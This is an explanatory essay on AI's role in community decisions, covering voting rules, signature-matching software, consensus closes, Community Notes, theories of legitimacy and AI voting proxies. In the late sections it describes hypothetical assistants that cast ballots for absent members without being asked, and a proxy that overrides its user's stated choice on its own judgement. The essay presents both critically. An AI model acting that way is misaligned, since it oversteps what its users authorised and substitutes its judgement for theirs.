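No rule meets all of them. Plurality fails the third. In the community's vote, it ranks hosting above the moderator, 40 to 35. Now suppose the 25 supporters of the gathering put the moderator first and the gathering second. They already preferred the moderator to hosting, so no member has changed her view about those two. But the moderator now has 60 first choices and ranks above hosting.

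Pairwise comparison meets the third condition but not the first. Suppose 34 members rank hosting, gathering, moderator; 33 rank gathering, moderator, hosting; and 33 rank moderator, hosting, gathering. Hosting beats the gathering 67 to 33, the gathering beats the moderator 67 to 33, and the moderator beats hosting 66 to 34. The group's preferences form a cycle, so someone has to add another rule to get a winner.

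An AI left to pick the rule for three options has to give up at least one of Arrow's conditions, and the ballots can't tell it which. More computing power doesn't help, because there is no hidden correct answer for it to find. (Rules based on scores rather than rankings fall outside Arrow's theorem, but then somebody has to decide whether one member's seven out of ten means the same as another's.)

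Some voting rules are better than others. Plurality picks hosting here, even though 60 of the 100 members rank it last, and that is hard to defend. An AI system might well know more about voting rules than anyone in the community and recommend a better one. The members could then consider its reasons and adopt the rule before they vote.

An AI that designs new rules needs a goal. Pournaras and colleagues describe a chapter by Talmon and colleagues in which the rules are meant to reflect historical patterns, community satisfaction and human values. These goals can conflict. For example, a rule that reproduces a community's past decisions will also reproduce the ones its members regret. So when an AI designs the rules, the decision shifts to whoever chooses its goal.

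Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, observe that a few people usually make the important choices in developing an AI system, and that nobody openly combines the preferences of everyone else with a stake in them. They propose treating a deployed AI system as a voting rule and judging it by the kinds of conditions May and Arrow used. The community could try a simple version of this by swapping the words "hosting" and "gathering" on every ballot and running the assistant again. If the winner doesn't swap too, the assistant isn't treating the options alike.

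### Which ballots count?

After a community chooses a rule, somebody still has to decide which ballots it applies to and how to read them. A person had to interpret the Idaho ballots on which voters marked the party label instead of the oval. Deciding eligibility also takes judgement, and software has already begun to handle some of those decisions.

North Carolina's 2024 signature-matching pilot divided that judgement between software, the State Board and county boards. In *Numbered Memo 2024-04*, the state's elections director, Bell (2024), set out the rules for the ten counties. The software compared the signature on each postal ballot's envelope with one on file. The State Board set the software's sensitivity, which determined how alike the two signatures had to be to match. A match ended the review. Otherwise, the county board looked at the signatures and voted on them in an open meeting.

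The sensitivity setting is a policy decision, though it looks technical. A stricter setting lets fewer forgeries through but flags more genuine voters, and an official cannot work out from facts about handwriting how many more flagged voters to accept for fewer forgeries.

Carolina Public Press reports that the software rejected 239 of 2,235 signatures, and that people who reviewed those 239 upheld only six of the rejections. The reviewers applied a different standard from the software. Under Bell's instructions, they presumed that each signature was genuine. They could reject it only if they found, beyond a reasonable doubt, that it differed from every signature on file in multiple, significant and obvious ways that they couldn't reasonably explain. The boards may have been right to accept some signatures that really did look different, so the 233 reversals don't show that the software made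 233 mistakes.

The pilot provides even less evidence about how often the software mistakenly accepts forged signatures. No person reviewed the 1,996 signatures it accepted, so nobody knows whether any were forged.

In Rowan County, the signature software flagged 24 of 308 ballots, and staff confirmed one of the flags. The average age of the flagged voters was 67, and the county's elections director said their handwriting had become shakier. People who vote by post may be older than average anyway, so this doesn't prove that older voters were more likely to be flagged, but it is a good reason to check before using the software in a real election. Jay DeLancy, a campaigner who had recommended signature software to lawmakers in 2018, changed his mind after reading the pilot's results.

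Outside the pilot, signature-matching software affects real votes. In other states that use it, a vote counts if the software finds a match, and a person makes the final decision on the rest, according to WRAL's *Durham one of 10 NC counties chosen to test new signature-matching rules*. An opinion piece in Common Dreams argues that an AI system should not make the final decision on a ballot if the public can't understand or examine its rules and error rates. The usual arrangement meets that standard for rejections, but the software makes the final decision on every ballot it accepts.

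### Turning comments into options

In many online communities, members write what they think before there is a ballot, and somebody turns their comments into a list of options. Language models are good at this kind of summary, so it can easily be mistaken for clerical work.

Suppose the 100 members write comments instead of ranking options. Forty want to spend the money on hosting, 35 on a moderator and 25 on a gathering. Among the hosting supporters, 22 want to stay with the current company and 18 want a cheaper one. If the assistant reports hosting as one option, hosting leads with 40. If it reports the two hosting choices separately, the moderator leads with 35. Both summaries are accurate. The assistant could also combine hosting and the moderator under "running the site", which would have 75 supporters but wouldn't show the community which of them to buy.

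A summary can change the outcome even if the members vote properly afterwards. Under plurality voting, putting two hosting options on the ballot may split their supporters and let the moderator win. Administrators who screen proposals have similar power over the ballot, but everyone knows they are screening.

The community can make the summary easier to challenge by publishing a table that shows each comment next to the option the assistant assigned it. A member who wrote "hosting, unless the gathering turns out cheap" can then correct her entry if the assistant misread it. Someone still has to choose whether to list one hosting option or two, so members need to see the draft list and be able to change it before voting starts.

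### Closing a discussion by consensus

Wikipedia editors settle many disputes through discussion rather than by majority vote. An editor who wasn't involved then "closes" the discussion by stating what consensus, if any, the others reached. Under Wikipedia's consensus policy, the quality of an argument matters more than whether it represents a majority view.

The closer is supposed to act like a clerk. A Wikipedia essay on closing discussions, written by volunteers and not official policy, describes the role as "descriptive, not prescriptive". The closer may use discretion in judging the discussion, but not the outcome. If she puts her own view of the dispute above the participants', she has cast a "supervote", which is the same thing as the commissioner's refusal to certify.

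The rest of the essay shows how hard it is to keep those apart. Closers should give more weight to arguments that rest on Wikipedia's policies and ignore those that misunderstand them. They should count a comment that just agrees with an earlier one only after the more substantial comments. As a very rough guide, a discussion with 30 to 70 percent support usually ends in "no consensus", and the strength of the arguments matters more near either boundary. According to the essay, closers differ about how much numbers should matter. If 68 of 100 editors favour a change, one careful closer could find a consensus and another could find none, and neither would have cast a supervote.

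Gao and Ji (2026) studied 47,030 discussions about deleting articles on the Chinese Wikipedia between 2020 and 2024. Hundreds of editors took part each year, but a volunteer closer made the binding decision about each article. That is a lot of power for one person, and the English Wikipedia's essay suggests limits on it. Closers should be neutral and explain their decisions, panels of typically three administrators should close the most contentious discussions, and the community can overturn a bad close.

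A language model can read a discussion of any length and has no history of quarrels with the participants, but to do this job it would also have to weigh the arguments, which is the part that needs judgement. Wikipedia's rules on AI mostly concern other activities. In March 2026 editors adopted a guideline against using language models to generate article text (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Wikipedia's information page on large language models advises editors not to have models write their discussion comments, though using one to polish their own words is acceptable. Others may strike or hide comments that are obviously generated.

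Neither that page nor Wikipedia's project page on artificial intelligence has a rule specifically about using a model to close a discussion. The project page records a general consensus "to prefer human decisions over machine-generated outcomes until the implications are better understood", and a close written by a model looks like such an outcome. It would be odd if a closer could discount a comment because a model wrote it but let a model decide what the participants had agreed.

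### A formula that a majority can't satisfy

The social network X uses a formula for a similar job in its Community Notes system. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful or not. The formula selects notes that people who usually disagree with each other find helpful, so a majority of helpful ratings isn't enough for X to show a note to everyone.

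It first uses past ratings to place the raters on a scale, with people who tend to rate alike close together. It then splits each rating into parts that reflect how generous the rater is in general, how well the note's slant suits people at her end of the scale, and how helpful the note is after allowing for everything else. The helpfulness part has to pass a threshold.

In a simplified example, two opposed camps rate notes 1 for helpful or 0 for unhelpful, and the average rating is 0.5. The first note gets 80 ratings from one camp, all helpful, and 20 from the other, all unhelpful. The formula attributes the whole difference between the camps to slant. It takes the midpoint of the camps' scores, 0.5, and subtracts the average rating of 0.5, so the note scores zero even though 80 percent of its ratings are helpful. The second note is rated helpful by 60 percent of each camp, so it scores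 0.6 minus 0.5, or 0.1, and ranks higher.

The formula that determines whether a note is shown is designed to break two of May's conditions. It doesn't treat showing and hiding a note equally, because a note stays hidden unless it passes the threshold. The effect of a rating also depends on who gave it. There is a good argument for this design, since under simple majority the larger camp could attach notes to the smaller camp's posts whenever it liked. But this is an argument about what the system is for, and people could reasonably reject it.

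Staff at X, then called Twitter, made that choice when they developed the system, which they launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. X publishes the code and the ratings, so outsiders can rerun the scoring to check whether X has followed its rule, but only X can change the rule.

In July 2025 X began a pilot that lets AI programs write notes too. X said at the launch that people would still rate the notes. In that arrangement the AI supplies some of the options, the volunteers supply the ratings, and the company's formula turns the ratings into a result.

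### Two honest clerks

A community can test any step it might give to an assistant by asking whether two honest, careful clerks with the same rules and ballots could reach different results. If they could, the step is a decision, and it needs an accountable decider, meaning a person who has to give reasons and whom the community can overrule or replace.

Even careful clerks can miscount. If one counts 30 votes for hosting and the other counts 29, they recount and one of them admits a mistake. But if only one of them finds a consensus, each may still think she is right after hours of discussion.

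Agreement between clerks shows that a task is clerical only if the clerks could have disagreed. Two copies of the same signature software at the same setting will always give the same answers, which shows only that the software is consistent. Another company's product, or the same product at a different setting, could reject different voters while following the same law. Likewise, an assistant that always closes discussions in the same way is applying one set of judgements to everybody, so closing them is still not clerical work.

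A random tie-break is a harder case. In 2017 an election for Virginia's House of Delegates depended on a single ballot. The voter had filled in the ovals for both candidates and drawn a line through one of them. Recount officials left the ballot out, which gave Shelly Simonds a one-vote win. The next day three judges counted it for her opponent, David Yancey, which tied the race at 11,608 votes each. In January 2018 an election official drew Yancey's name from a bowl, and his party kept its majority in the chamber.

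The judges' reading of the ballot was clearly a decision, since the recount officials had looked at the same marks and reached a different result. The draw also looks like a decision, because two honest officials drawing from separate bowls would pick different names half the time. But neither official would have judged anything, and neither could claim that the name she drew was the better choice.

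The test works for ties broken by lot if the result of the draw is among the things both clerks receive, because clerks given the same slip of paper will declare the same winner. Carrying out a draw is therefore clerical, but choosing to break ties by lot, instead of voting again or letting the owner decide, is part of choosing the rule.

A random draw needs witnesses, though not an accountable decider, because an official who draws in private can pick whichever name she likes. So can an AI assistant that announces the result of a coin toss nobody saw. Language models also tend to favour some numbers over others when asked to pick one at random. The community would do better to agree that the last digit of the first number in next Saturday's national lottery will settle a tie between two options, with even for one and odd for the other.

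## What makes a result binding on those who voted against it?

Suppose the community of 100 ran its vote properly. The members agreed on plurality beforehand and published a list of the votes that anyone can count. Hosting won with 30 votes, against 27 for the gathering and 14 for the moderator. The member who holds the bank card voted for the gathering and still thinks hosting is a waste of money. Does she have to pay the hosting bill?

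Most people would say she has to pay. Explaining why is harder, because 41 of the 71 voters wanted something else and she may well be right about the money. The reason determines whether she would still have to pay if an AI system had picked the winner.

### Having a duty and being willing

A result can bind people who refuse to accept it. The Otero County commissioners' refusal to certify didn't weaken the voters' claim. If the owner made up the totals and nobody found out, the members might accept the result, but it wouldn't bind them.

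Some scholars would still call the made-up result legitimate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), the sociologist Max Weber used the word for people's belief in an authority, because that belief helps to explain why social orders last. Philosophers mostly use it for a justified claim to rule. David Beetham took a position in between, that power is legitimate if the beliefs of the people under it would justify it, whether or not they think it legitimate. The members believe that honest votes bind them, so by their own standard they are not bound by the made-up totals.

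### Four accounts of the duty

The card holder may have to pay because she agreed to. John Locke argued in 1690 that nobody comes under another person's political power without consenting, and that people who join a political body become obliged to accept what its majority decides. He reasoned that joining would change nothing if they could ignore the majority whenever they lost.

Most people, however, never agreed to the government they live under. David Hume objected that nearly all states began in violence. Some of Locke's defenders count staying in a country as tacit consent, but Estlund (2009) points out in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that nobody can consent without intending to. An online community fits Locke's account better than a country, because people choose to join and can easily leave. But someone who joined eight years ago to chat may never have agreed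 to votes about money, let alone to an AI system's role in them.

Fairness gives her a reason to obey that doesn't depend on what she signed. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, describes the view that citizens should obey democratic laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them, even if democracy isn't likely to make the best decisions. Christiano (2011), in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality*, defends a demanding version. He argues that because people disagree about what justice requires, a society has to treat its members as equals in a way that each of them can see. This public equality, as he calls it, requires an equal say in common decisions, basic liberal rights and an economic minimum. People who disagree about nearly everything else can still see that they have one vote each.

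If the card holder withholds the money, she puts her own judgement above everyone else's. Christiano has compared this to "treating myself like a god or the others like children". Jason Brennan, a critic of democracy, quotes and disputes the line on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians (2016), and calls the argument partly semiotic, meaning that it depends on what disobedience expresses. The card holder may not look down on anyone and may merely think the others are wrong about hosting, but she can think so and still pay. If she doesn't pay, her opinion alone settles the matter, whatever she feels about them.

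Christiano's argument also limits what a majority can do. A vote that clearly violates somebody's basic rights no longer treats people as equals, so it loses its authority. The violation can be small, as in his example of a legislature that bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. According to the University of Arizona's *The Constitution of Equality*, a summary of his book, persistent minorities weaken democratic authority too. If the members who like to meet in person had lost every vote for ten years, the card holder would have a better case. Christiano also thinks majority decisions suit groups whose members have roughly equal stakes. A member who lives too far away to attend has less at stake in a gathering than the regulars do.

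Estlund thinks fairness leaves out whether a procedure tends to get things right. He uses the jury trial as his model. A jailer, who is in the same position as the card holder, shouldn't free a prisoner because he believes the jury made a mistake, and a vigilante shouldn't punish a defendant whom the jury acquitted. But if courts picked the guilty at random, it would be hard to see why either should respect the verdict. The verdict binds them, even when it is wrong, because it came from a procedure that is good at finding the truth. Estlund calls the matching view of democracy epistemic proceduralism ("epistemic" means to do with knowledge).

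Estlund holds that a procedure can bind those who voted against its result only if it does better than chance and is the most accurate of the procedures that every reasonable point of view could accept. An objection to majority rule doesn't count if it rests on wanting to be king or believing that one's own race should rule, however many people share it. Estlund argues that reasonable people who never agreed to the procedure still have a duty to comply, because refusing to agree would have been wrong, and a wrongful refusal doesn't release anyone. Followers of Locke such as John Simmons reject this type of argument because they think having a good reason to agree is different from agreeing.

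On one view, a result binds people when it is a good one. Joseph Raz's more careful version, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that someone normally has authority over you if you would do better at what you already have reason to do by following their instructions than by using your own judgement. The card holder wants the site to survive but knows nothing about servers. If the community's votes are a better guide than her own judgement, she should follow them instead of weighing them against her own arguments about hosting.

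But people disagree about which results are good. Estlund points out in *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* that if only correct decisions bind, nearly half of the voters may deny that a majority decision binds them. Jean-Jacques Rousseau's solution was to say that losing a vote proves the loser was mistaken about what the community as a whole wanted.

Condorcet's jury theorem gives Rousseau's view some support. If 71 people choose independently between two options, and each has a 60 percent chance of picking the better one, the majority will pick it about 96 percent of the time. But if 70 of them copy the 71st, the figure drops to 60 percent. Estlund thinks the theorem can't be applied to real democracies, and his own account needs only a modest advantage over chance. Unlike Rousseau's, it also allows the card holder to keep believing she was right.

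### A coin, a secret count and an uninvited expert

All four accounts support paying the bill after an ordinary, well-run vote, though the good-results account does so only if such votes tend to turn out well. The accounts differ on less ordinary cases.

| Account | A coin toss that all agreed to | A correct count that nobody can check | A wise ruling by an expert nobody chose |
|---|---|---|---|
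| Consent | Binds | Binds if members knowingly agreed to such a count | Doesn't bind |
| Fair procedure | Binds | Doesn't bind, if equality has to be visible | Doesn't bind |
| Epistemic proceduralism | Has little force apart from the agreement | Probably doesn't bind | Doesn't bind |
| Good results | Binds if the options are about equally good | Binds if votes are a good guide | Binds |

Suppose all 100 members, tired of arguing, agree to toss a coin between hosting and the gathering, and the gathering wins. The hosting supporters seem to have no complaint, since they agreed to the toss and it gave both options the same chance.

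Estlund argues that fairness is not enough, because a coin toss is as fair as a vote. If we wanted only a fair procedure from democracy, we could toss a coin and save the money we spend on campaigns and debates. But citizens would have little reason to obey laws chosen that way. A defender of fairness can answer that a vote tends to pick what most people think best, and that this matters even if most people are wrong. If 90 members want hosting and 10 want the gathering, a coin toss still gives the gathering an even chance.

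A vote is also better than a coin toss by Christiano's standard, because nobody has a say in how a coin lands. The toss binds the community because its members had their say when they agreed to it. If the owner had tossed the coin without asking anyone, the toss would have been an arbitrary way to spend other people's money.

Suppose the assistant takes the votes in private messages, counts them correctly, deletes them and announces totals of 30, 27 and 14. If members knew this would happen and agreed to it, a follower of Locke can say the result binds them, but if they assumed they would get a list to check, they agreed to a different procedure.

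The assistant gave every vote the same weight, but no member can see that it did. Christiano's test is for the principles that govern a society, but his reasoning extends to counting votes. A secret count fails that test, however accurate it is. Estlund's conditions are also hard to meet, because a reasonable member could doubt that a language model counts accurately. Her doubt would be weaker if the assistant had matched a public hand count 50 times in a row.

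Something seems wrong with this count even though its result was right, because the card holder can't tell it from a rigged one and so can't know whether she has a duty to pay. Someone who judges counts only by their results has to deny this. They can reply that uncheckable counts will go wrong sooner or later. That is true, but it is a reason to replace the system and doesn't explain what is wrong with a count that happened to be right. Germany's constitutional court treated the two questions separately when it ruled against uncheckable voting computers but left the parliament they had helped to elect in office.

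Finally, suppose a retired engineer reads the discussion, works out that the site will fail within months without new hosting, and rules that the money must go there. She is right, but nobody asked her to decide. Estlund's reply to such people is "what makes you boss?" He calls it the expert/boss fallacy to conclude that someone is in charge because they know best. He notes that even a doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent rather than from medical knowledge.

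Religion shows why he resists that step. If people who know the truth should rule, then followers of the true religion, whichever it is, should rule over everyone who honestly doubts it. Few people would accept this from a religion other than their own. Similarly, a reasonable member may still doubt the engineer's expertise even if the engineer is right.

Only the results account gives the engineer authority. On this account, if members would look after the site better by obeying her than by thinking for themselves, she has authority over them even if nobody appointed her. This is partly right, because it would be foolish to let the site die out of pride. But the members can get nearly all the benefit of her knowledge by listening to her and then voting for hosting, without making her boss. Replacing the engineer with an AI system doesn't change the argument, unless the system's accuracy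 is so well established that no reasonable member could doubt it.

### Input, throughput and output

Political scientists sort these arguments into input and output arguments, terms taken from systems theory. In *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, Scharpf (1998) asks what could create a moral duty to obey decisions that conflict with one's own preferences, which is the card holder's problem. He finds both kinds of argument in Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. Input arguments (by the people) justify a decision because it expresses what people want, while output arguments (for the people) justify it because it serves their common interest.

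Scharpf argues that input alone can justify majority rule only if the majority cares about the minority's welfare, which takes a strong sense of belonging together. Suppose 60 members vote to make the other 40 pay all the community's bills. Even if everyone voted and the count was perfect, it is hard to see why the 40 should pay. Democracies don't rely on the majority to care, so they add individual rights, independent courts and other checks. A forum of people with a shared hobby might manage without many of these, but a DAO whose token holders joined to make money probably couldn't.

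Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* adds throughput, the process between input and output. She judges it by whether it is effective, transparent and open to the people it affects, and whether those who run it are accountable. In the community, input includes who votes and what is on the ballot, throughput includes the count and the handling of doubtful ballots, and output is whether the money does any good.

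According to Schmidt, people may put up with low participation if the policies are good, or with mediocre policies if they had a real say. A good process is unlikely to make up for bad policies or for having no say, but a corrupt or incompetent process makes people doubt everything else. If the assistant lost ten ballots, members would distrust the result even if they had all voted and hosting was a sensible choice. So an AI system that counts votes slightly better than people do would probably add little to a decision's legitimacy, but a botched count could ruin it.

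Schmidt offers throughput as a standard for judging institutions, but this part of her argument is about how the public reacts. It therefore bears more on whether people will accept a result than on whether they have a duty to accept it.

### Losing gracefully

"Losers' consent" is political scientists' term for the willingness of people on the losing side to treat a result as legitimate. It is a kind of acceptance and has little to do with Locke's idea of consent, because a loser can give it grudgingly and without having promised anything. Mike Pence showed it in January 2021, when he presided over the count that confirmed his own defeat. Any group that votes needs a good deal of it, and in the community's vote the losers outnumbered the winners.

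In *AI and Collective Decisions*, an April 2026 preprint, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues tested whether AI could help people accept losing a vote. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays study participants, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Each participant voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to reduce inequality, and strongly favouring domestic job applicants over foreign ones. After each vote, participants read on a screen that the proposal had passed or failed.

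About half of the participants had earlier spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Separately, about half saw an interactive map of the crowd before they learned the result. A language model had read the interviews and placed each interviewee on the map by how likely they were to support the proposal. Participants who saw the map had to open three profiles, from people with low, medium and high support, where they could read excerpts and listen to the person's recorded voice. The four resulting groups, of 42 to 48 people each, got both the interview and the map, only the interview, only the map, or neither.

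However they voted, participants saw on screen that they had lost. The votes were simulated. For those who saw the map, the researchers had chosen the profiles so that most of the crowd appeared to disagree with the participant about the $30 wage.

Among people who hadn't done the interview, the map raised trust in the outcome by 0.71 standard deviations, enough to move a typical participant from the middle of the group to about the 76th percentile. Understanding of the decision rose by 0.77, but willingness to go along with it rose by only 0.34, and that estimate just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The map seems to have made losing easier to bear, but it had no measurable effect on support for the policies themselves.

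The interview made people feel more heard, but had little effect on most other measures. It also seems to have weakened the map's effect. The paper's estimates, added together, imply that the map raised trust by only about 0.18 among people who had done the interview. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants felt more invested and reacted more strongly when decisions went against them. If so, a community that asks its members for their life stories and then decides against them may make things worse. But the interviewed participants had all returned for a second session a week later, while the others were new recruits, so the groups may have differed from the start.

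The sample was small, and the experiment couldn't show which part of the map produced the effect. It might have been the voices, the life stories or simply seeing how opinion was spread. Participants risked nothing by promising to respect a pretend decision, whereas the card holder has to hand over real money. They also believed that they had lost to a majority of other people, so the results provide little evidence about how people react when an AI system makes the decision.

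In follow-up interviews, a participant who hadn't seen the map used the word "rigged". Some who had seen it also wondered whether the percentages were real, though one of them was reassured by hearing their own recorded voice. The recordings were genuine, but the participants were right to suspect the results, because the researchers had fixed every one in advance in order to study people who lost. The map raised trust in decisions that no majority had made, and a dishonest administrator could presumably use one the same way.

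### What people say about AI deciders

The non-profit Collective Intelligence Project surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries for the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, published in August 2026. Asked how they would most like their communities to make decisions, 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide for themselves. Only 8.4 percent chose a human who decides for them, and only 3.7 percent chose an AI that does.

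The survey then asked people to suppose that AI decides more accurately than humans do. Even so, 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence. Like Estlund, these respondents apparently distinguish being right from having the authority to decide.

Yet 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than elected representatives. This needn't contradict the other answers, because someone can expect an AI to choose well and still not want it in charge. The result may also reflect a low opinion of politicians. Nearly half of respondents (45.8 percent) felt that their own opinion mattered "a little" or "not at all" in the place where they most wanted it to count.

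Respondents were more willing to let AI help with the discussion. About 31 percent were comfortable having it write their arguments and 27 percent having it present them, but only 9.5 percent would send it to a meeting in their place. 13.5 percent would base new rules on common ground that AI finds between people.

The organisation recruited its participants through Prolific, and 67 percent of them were under 35. They were also more urban and more used to digital technology than most people, and the organisation says they don't represent their countries. The results may be a better guide to the members of an online forum than to a national electorate. The organisation also has its own view, since it calls handing decisions to AI "democratic surrender". Few respondents can have lived under an AI decider, so their answers might change after a year of good decisions or one terrible decision.

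### What acceptance can tell us about legitimacy

Even if all 1,103 respondents had welcomed an AI decider, that wouldn't oblige the card holder to obey one, because strangers can't consent for her. A survey of the members would be more useful because it could show whether everyone might agree to a proposal to use AI, but answering a survey question isn't the same as agreeing to be bound.

On Christiano's account, it matters whether people can see that a decision treated them as equals. Experiments can help measure this, and participants who saw the map reported understanding the decisions better. But the decision must also have actually treated them as equals, which a questionnaire about their impressions can't establish.

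For Estlund, the number of people who object matters less than whether their objections are reasonable. The survey helps somewhat because it also collected reasons. At least 45 percent of every demographic group it measured agreed that humans should make the decisions because they, and not the AI, have to live with the results. A reasonable person could hold that view, which counts against giving an AI the power to decide. But whether the view is reasonable has to be settled by argument, not by how many people agree with it. Whether an AI's decisions produce good results also has to be checked directly, because people's opinions about how well it decides can't establish that.

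Acceptance still matters a lot in practice. An online community has no police, so a legitimate vote for hosting will achieve nothing if the card holder won't pay and the other members do nothing about it. Before giving an AI system any part in its votes, a community would do well to find out how the losers are likely to react.

To learn whether people object to AI deciders as such, researchers would have to give participants the same unwelcome decision and vary only whether it came from a person, an AI system, or a person with an AI's advice. The decision should also take something from them, such as some of their payment for the study. Fulay and colleagues didn't vary the decider, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about preferences rather than giving anyone a decision to obey.

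## Should an AI vote in a member's place?

When the community of 100 voted on its shared fund, 29 members didn't take part, and hosting won by three votes. The assistant then filled in the missing ballots from old forum posts, and the gathering won instead. Those members had never asked it to vote for them, so they can fairly say the ballots weren't theirs. The case is harder when a member does ask. She may care how the community spends the money but have no time to read about hosting contracts, and a proxy that knows her views might serve her better than no vote.

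### Too many votes for one person

Vitalik Buterin made the case for AI proxies in February 2026. He sees limited human attention as the basic problem of DAOs and other democratic systems, according to Traders Union's *Vitalik Buterin outlines AI vision for decentralized governance*. DAO members may have to judge thousands of proposals in many fields, and most people lack the time or knowledge for even one field. They can give their votes to a human delegate, but then they lose their continuing influence, and power concentrates in a small group of delegates. Buterin would instead give each person a "personal governance agent", a private language model that learns from that person's writing. Having a separate agent for everyone matters to his plan because he considers AI becoming the government dystopian.

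Low turnout adds to the power of the large token holders, or "whales", who often decide a DAO's votes, as Fortune (2026) reports. Suppose three wallets hold 5 percent of the tokens and always vote, while all the other owners together vote with only 4 percent. The three wallets cast more than half of the votes. If everyone else had a proxy, their share would fall to 5 percent. (Proxies would do nothing about a holder with 51 percent of all the tokens.)

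Offering people a vote doesn't seem to be enough to get them to use it. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote on their behalf. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025) report in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* that when Vanguard, a large fund company, ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy from a short list, only 2 percent of those eligible signed up. They propose giving each investor an AI proxy instead, though they haven't tried it. But choosing once from a list takes little time, so many of the investors who didn't sign up may not care how their shares are voted, in which case a proxy would have no preferences of theirs to represent.

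Some of Buterin's critics would rather have people cast their own votes. BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us*, a pitch for a system that was still only a design, objects that an agent interprets its owner's values when she could express them herself. Under this design, people would vote in secret, AI systems could only read, and nobody would see any results until a fixed time in the evening. The objection is good, but the design makes the shortage of attention worse, because participants would make seven decisions a day and might spend an hour or two on them. It also gives more weight to people with a record of good ethical judgement, so somebody or something would have to grade that judgement.

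### From an interview to a vote

A public website called Habermolt shows how a proxy can work in practice. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) built it and describe it in *HABERMOLT*. The site's agents choose a statement that a group of users could agree on. They don't cast binding votes, but a proxy for the community's fund would need most of the same steps.

The agent interviews its user and saves what it considers worth keeping in a text file. The user also sets how often it looks for new discussions. When it finds one, it checks whether it has enough information about her to take part, and if so writes a short opinion in her name. It can also propose a statement for the whole group if it judges that the existing ones leave out something important.

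Each agent then ranks all the proposed statements. The site combines the rankings with the Schulze method, which compares the options in pairs and has an extra rule to find a winner when the group's preferences form a cycle. If somebody adds a statement later, the site puts it in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents next look, so each user's ranking temporarily includes a placement that neither she nor her agent chose.

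Once a week, a language model picks the action by the user's agent that seems most likely to misrepresent her, and the site emails her about it. She can rewrite the opinion, change the ranking, correct the saved text or withdraw. The site then recalculates the winner. A weekly email suits a discussion with no deadline, but if the vote sends money, the email could easily arrive after the payment.

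Fulay and colleagues propose a proxy for shareholders in which a language model estimates the probability that an investor would support a motion, based on her answers to questions about her views. The fund can round each estimate to a yes or a no, or add up the probabilities, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose 100 investors have equal stakes and the model estimates that each is 60 percent likely to vote yes. Adding the probabilities gives a vote of 60 to 40, but rounding gives 100 to 0, so a fund that rounds could report a unanimous vote even though the estimates imply that about 40 investors would disagree.

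### Following instructions or using judgement

A member can tell her proxy to vote against any payment over $500, or she can tell it to do whatever is best. The first instruction leaves the proxy little to decide. Anyone who knows the instruction can work out how the proxy should have voted, and a short program could replace the language model. Such a program would also be easier to check. Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, that people can formally verify that a rule-based bot follows its specification, but current methods can't do this for a large language model.

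However, the proxy will soon face votes that her instruction doesn't cover. If the community votes on whether to ban a troublesome user, a rule about payments is no help. The proxy has to abstain, ask her or use its own judgement.

Political theorists call a representative who follows the voters' wishes a delegate and one who uses independent judgement a trustee. Edmund Burke took the trustee's side when he told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he owed them his judgement. Fulay and colleagues describe their proxies as delegates, but hope that later versions could predict how an investor would vote if she had much more time and knowledge. That would make the proxies closer to trustees.

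Suppose a member has told her proxy that she wants the gathering. It reads the server logs, concludes that the site will soon fail, and votes for hosting because she would want that if she had read the logs. It may be right, but she can't prove it wrong, since the well-informed version of her doesn't exist. A proxy that always votes the way its maker prefers could use the same excuse. She would be better off if the proxy showed her the logs before the deadline and let her decide whether to change her mind. Fulay and colleagues suggest studying a similar approach, in which an AI presents its reasoning to the investor to consider.

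### Agreeing with the winners

The most impressive figure in favour of AI voters comes from *DAO-AI* (Capponi, Gliozzo and colleagues, 2025), which tested a system built on a language model on 3,383 past proposals from eight decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). For each proposal, the system gathered the text, the forum discussion, similar past proposals and the votes so far, then picked an option. Its choice matched the final result 92.5 percent of the time, compared with 76.6 percent for the average voter among people who had voted at least five times. Capponi and colleagues conclude that such a system could stand in for the average voter.

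The system probably matched most results because most of the votes weren't close. In the median proposal, the winning option had 99 percent of the voting power. On the 156 proposals where the winner had 60 percent or less, the system matched the result only 54 percent of the time. It is less likely that the system just copied the leading option, because it still matched 91.7 percent of the results when it had to choose at the start, without the discussion or any votes.

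Even a perfect score for matching results wouldn't show that the system represented each member. Suppose the community holds ten votes and each ends 70 to 30. A program that casts all 100 members' votes for the winning side would match the result every time while misstating 30 members' views in every vote. If the same 30 people lose each time, the program never represents them. Christiano argues that persistent minorities like this one weaken a democracy's authority, and the program would conceal this one by recording all ten votes as unanimous.

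The system in the DAO study was instructed to choose the option that would "maximize the organization's long-term growth", which makes it a trustee for the organisation rather than a representative of any particular member. If a member wanted the DAO to hand its money back and close, the system would vote against her.

Capponi and colleagues also looked at whether token prices rose around each decision. In three of their four categories of proposals, prices rose after 46 to 52 percent of the choices that the system favoured. In the fourth and smallest category, they rose after 32 percent. For the options that voters adopted, the figures were 46 to 48 percent. But the system favoured the winning option in more than nine cases out of ten, so the two sets of figures mostly cover the same decisions.

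One result does help the case for proxies. On the 156 close votes, the system agreed with an average of 67 percent of voters but only 45 percent of the voting power. Its choices were closer to those of ordinary members than to those of large holders, although nobody had instructed it to favor ordinary members.

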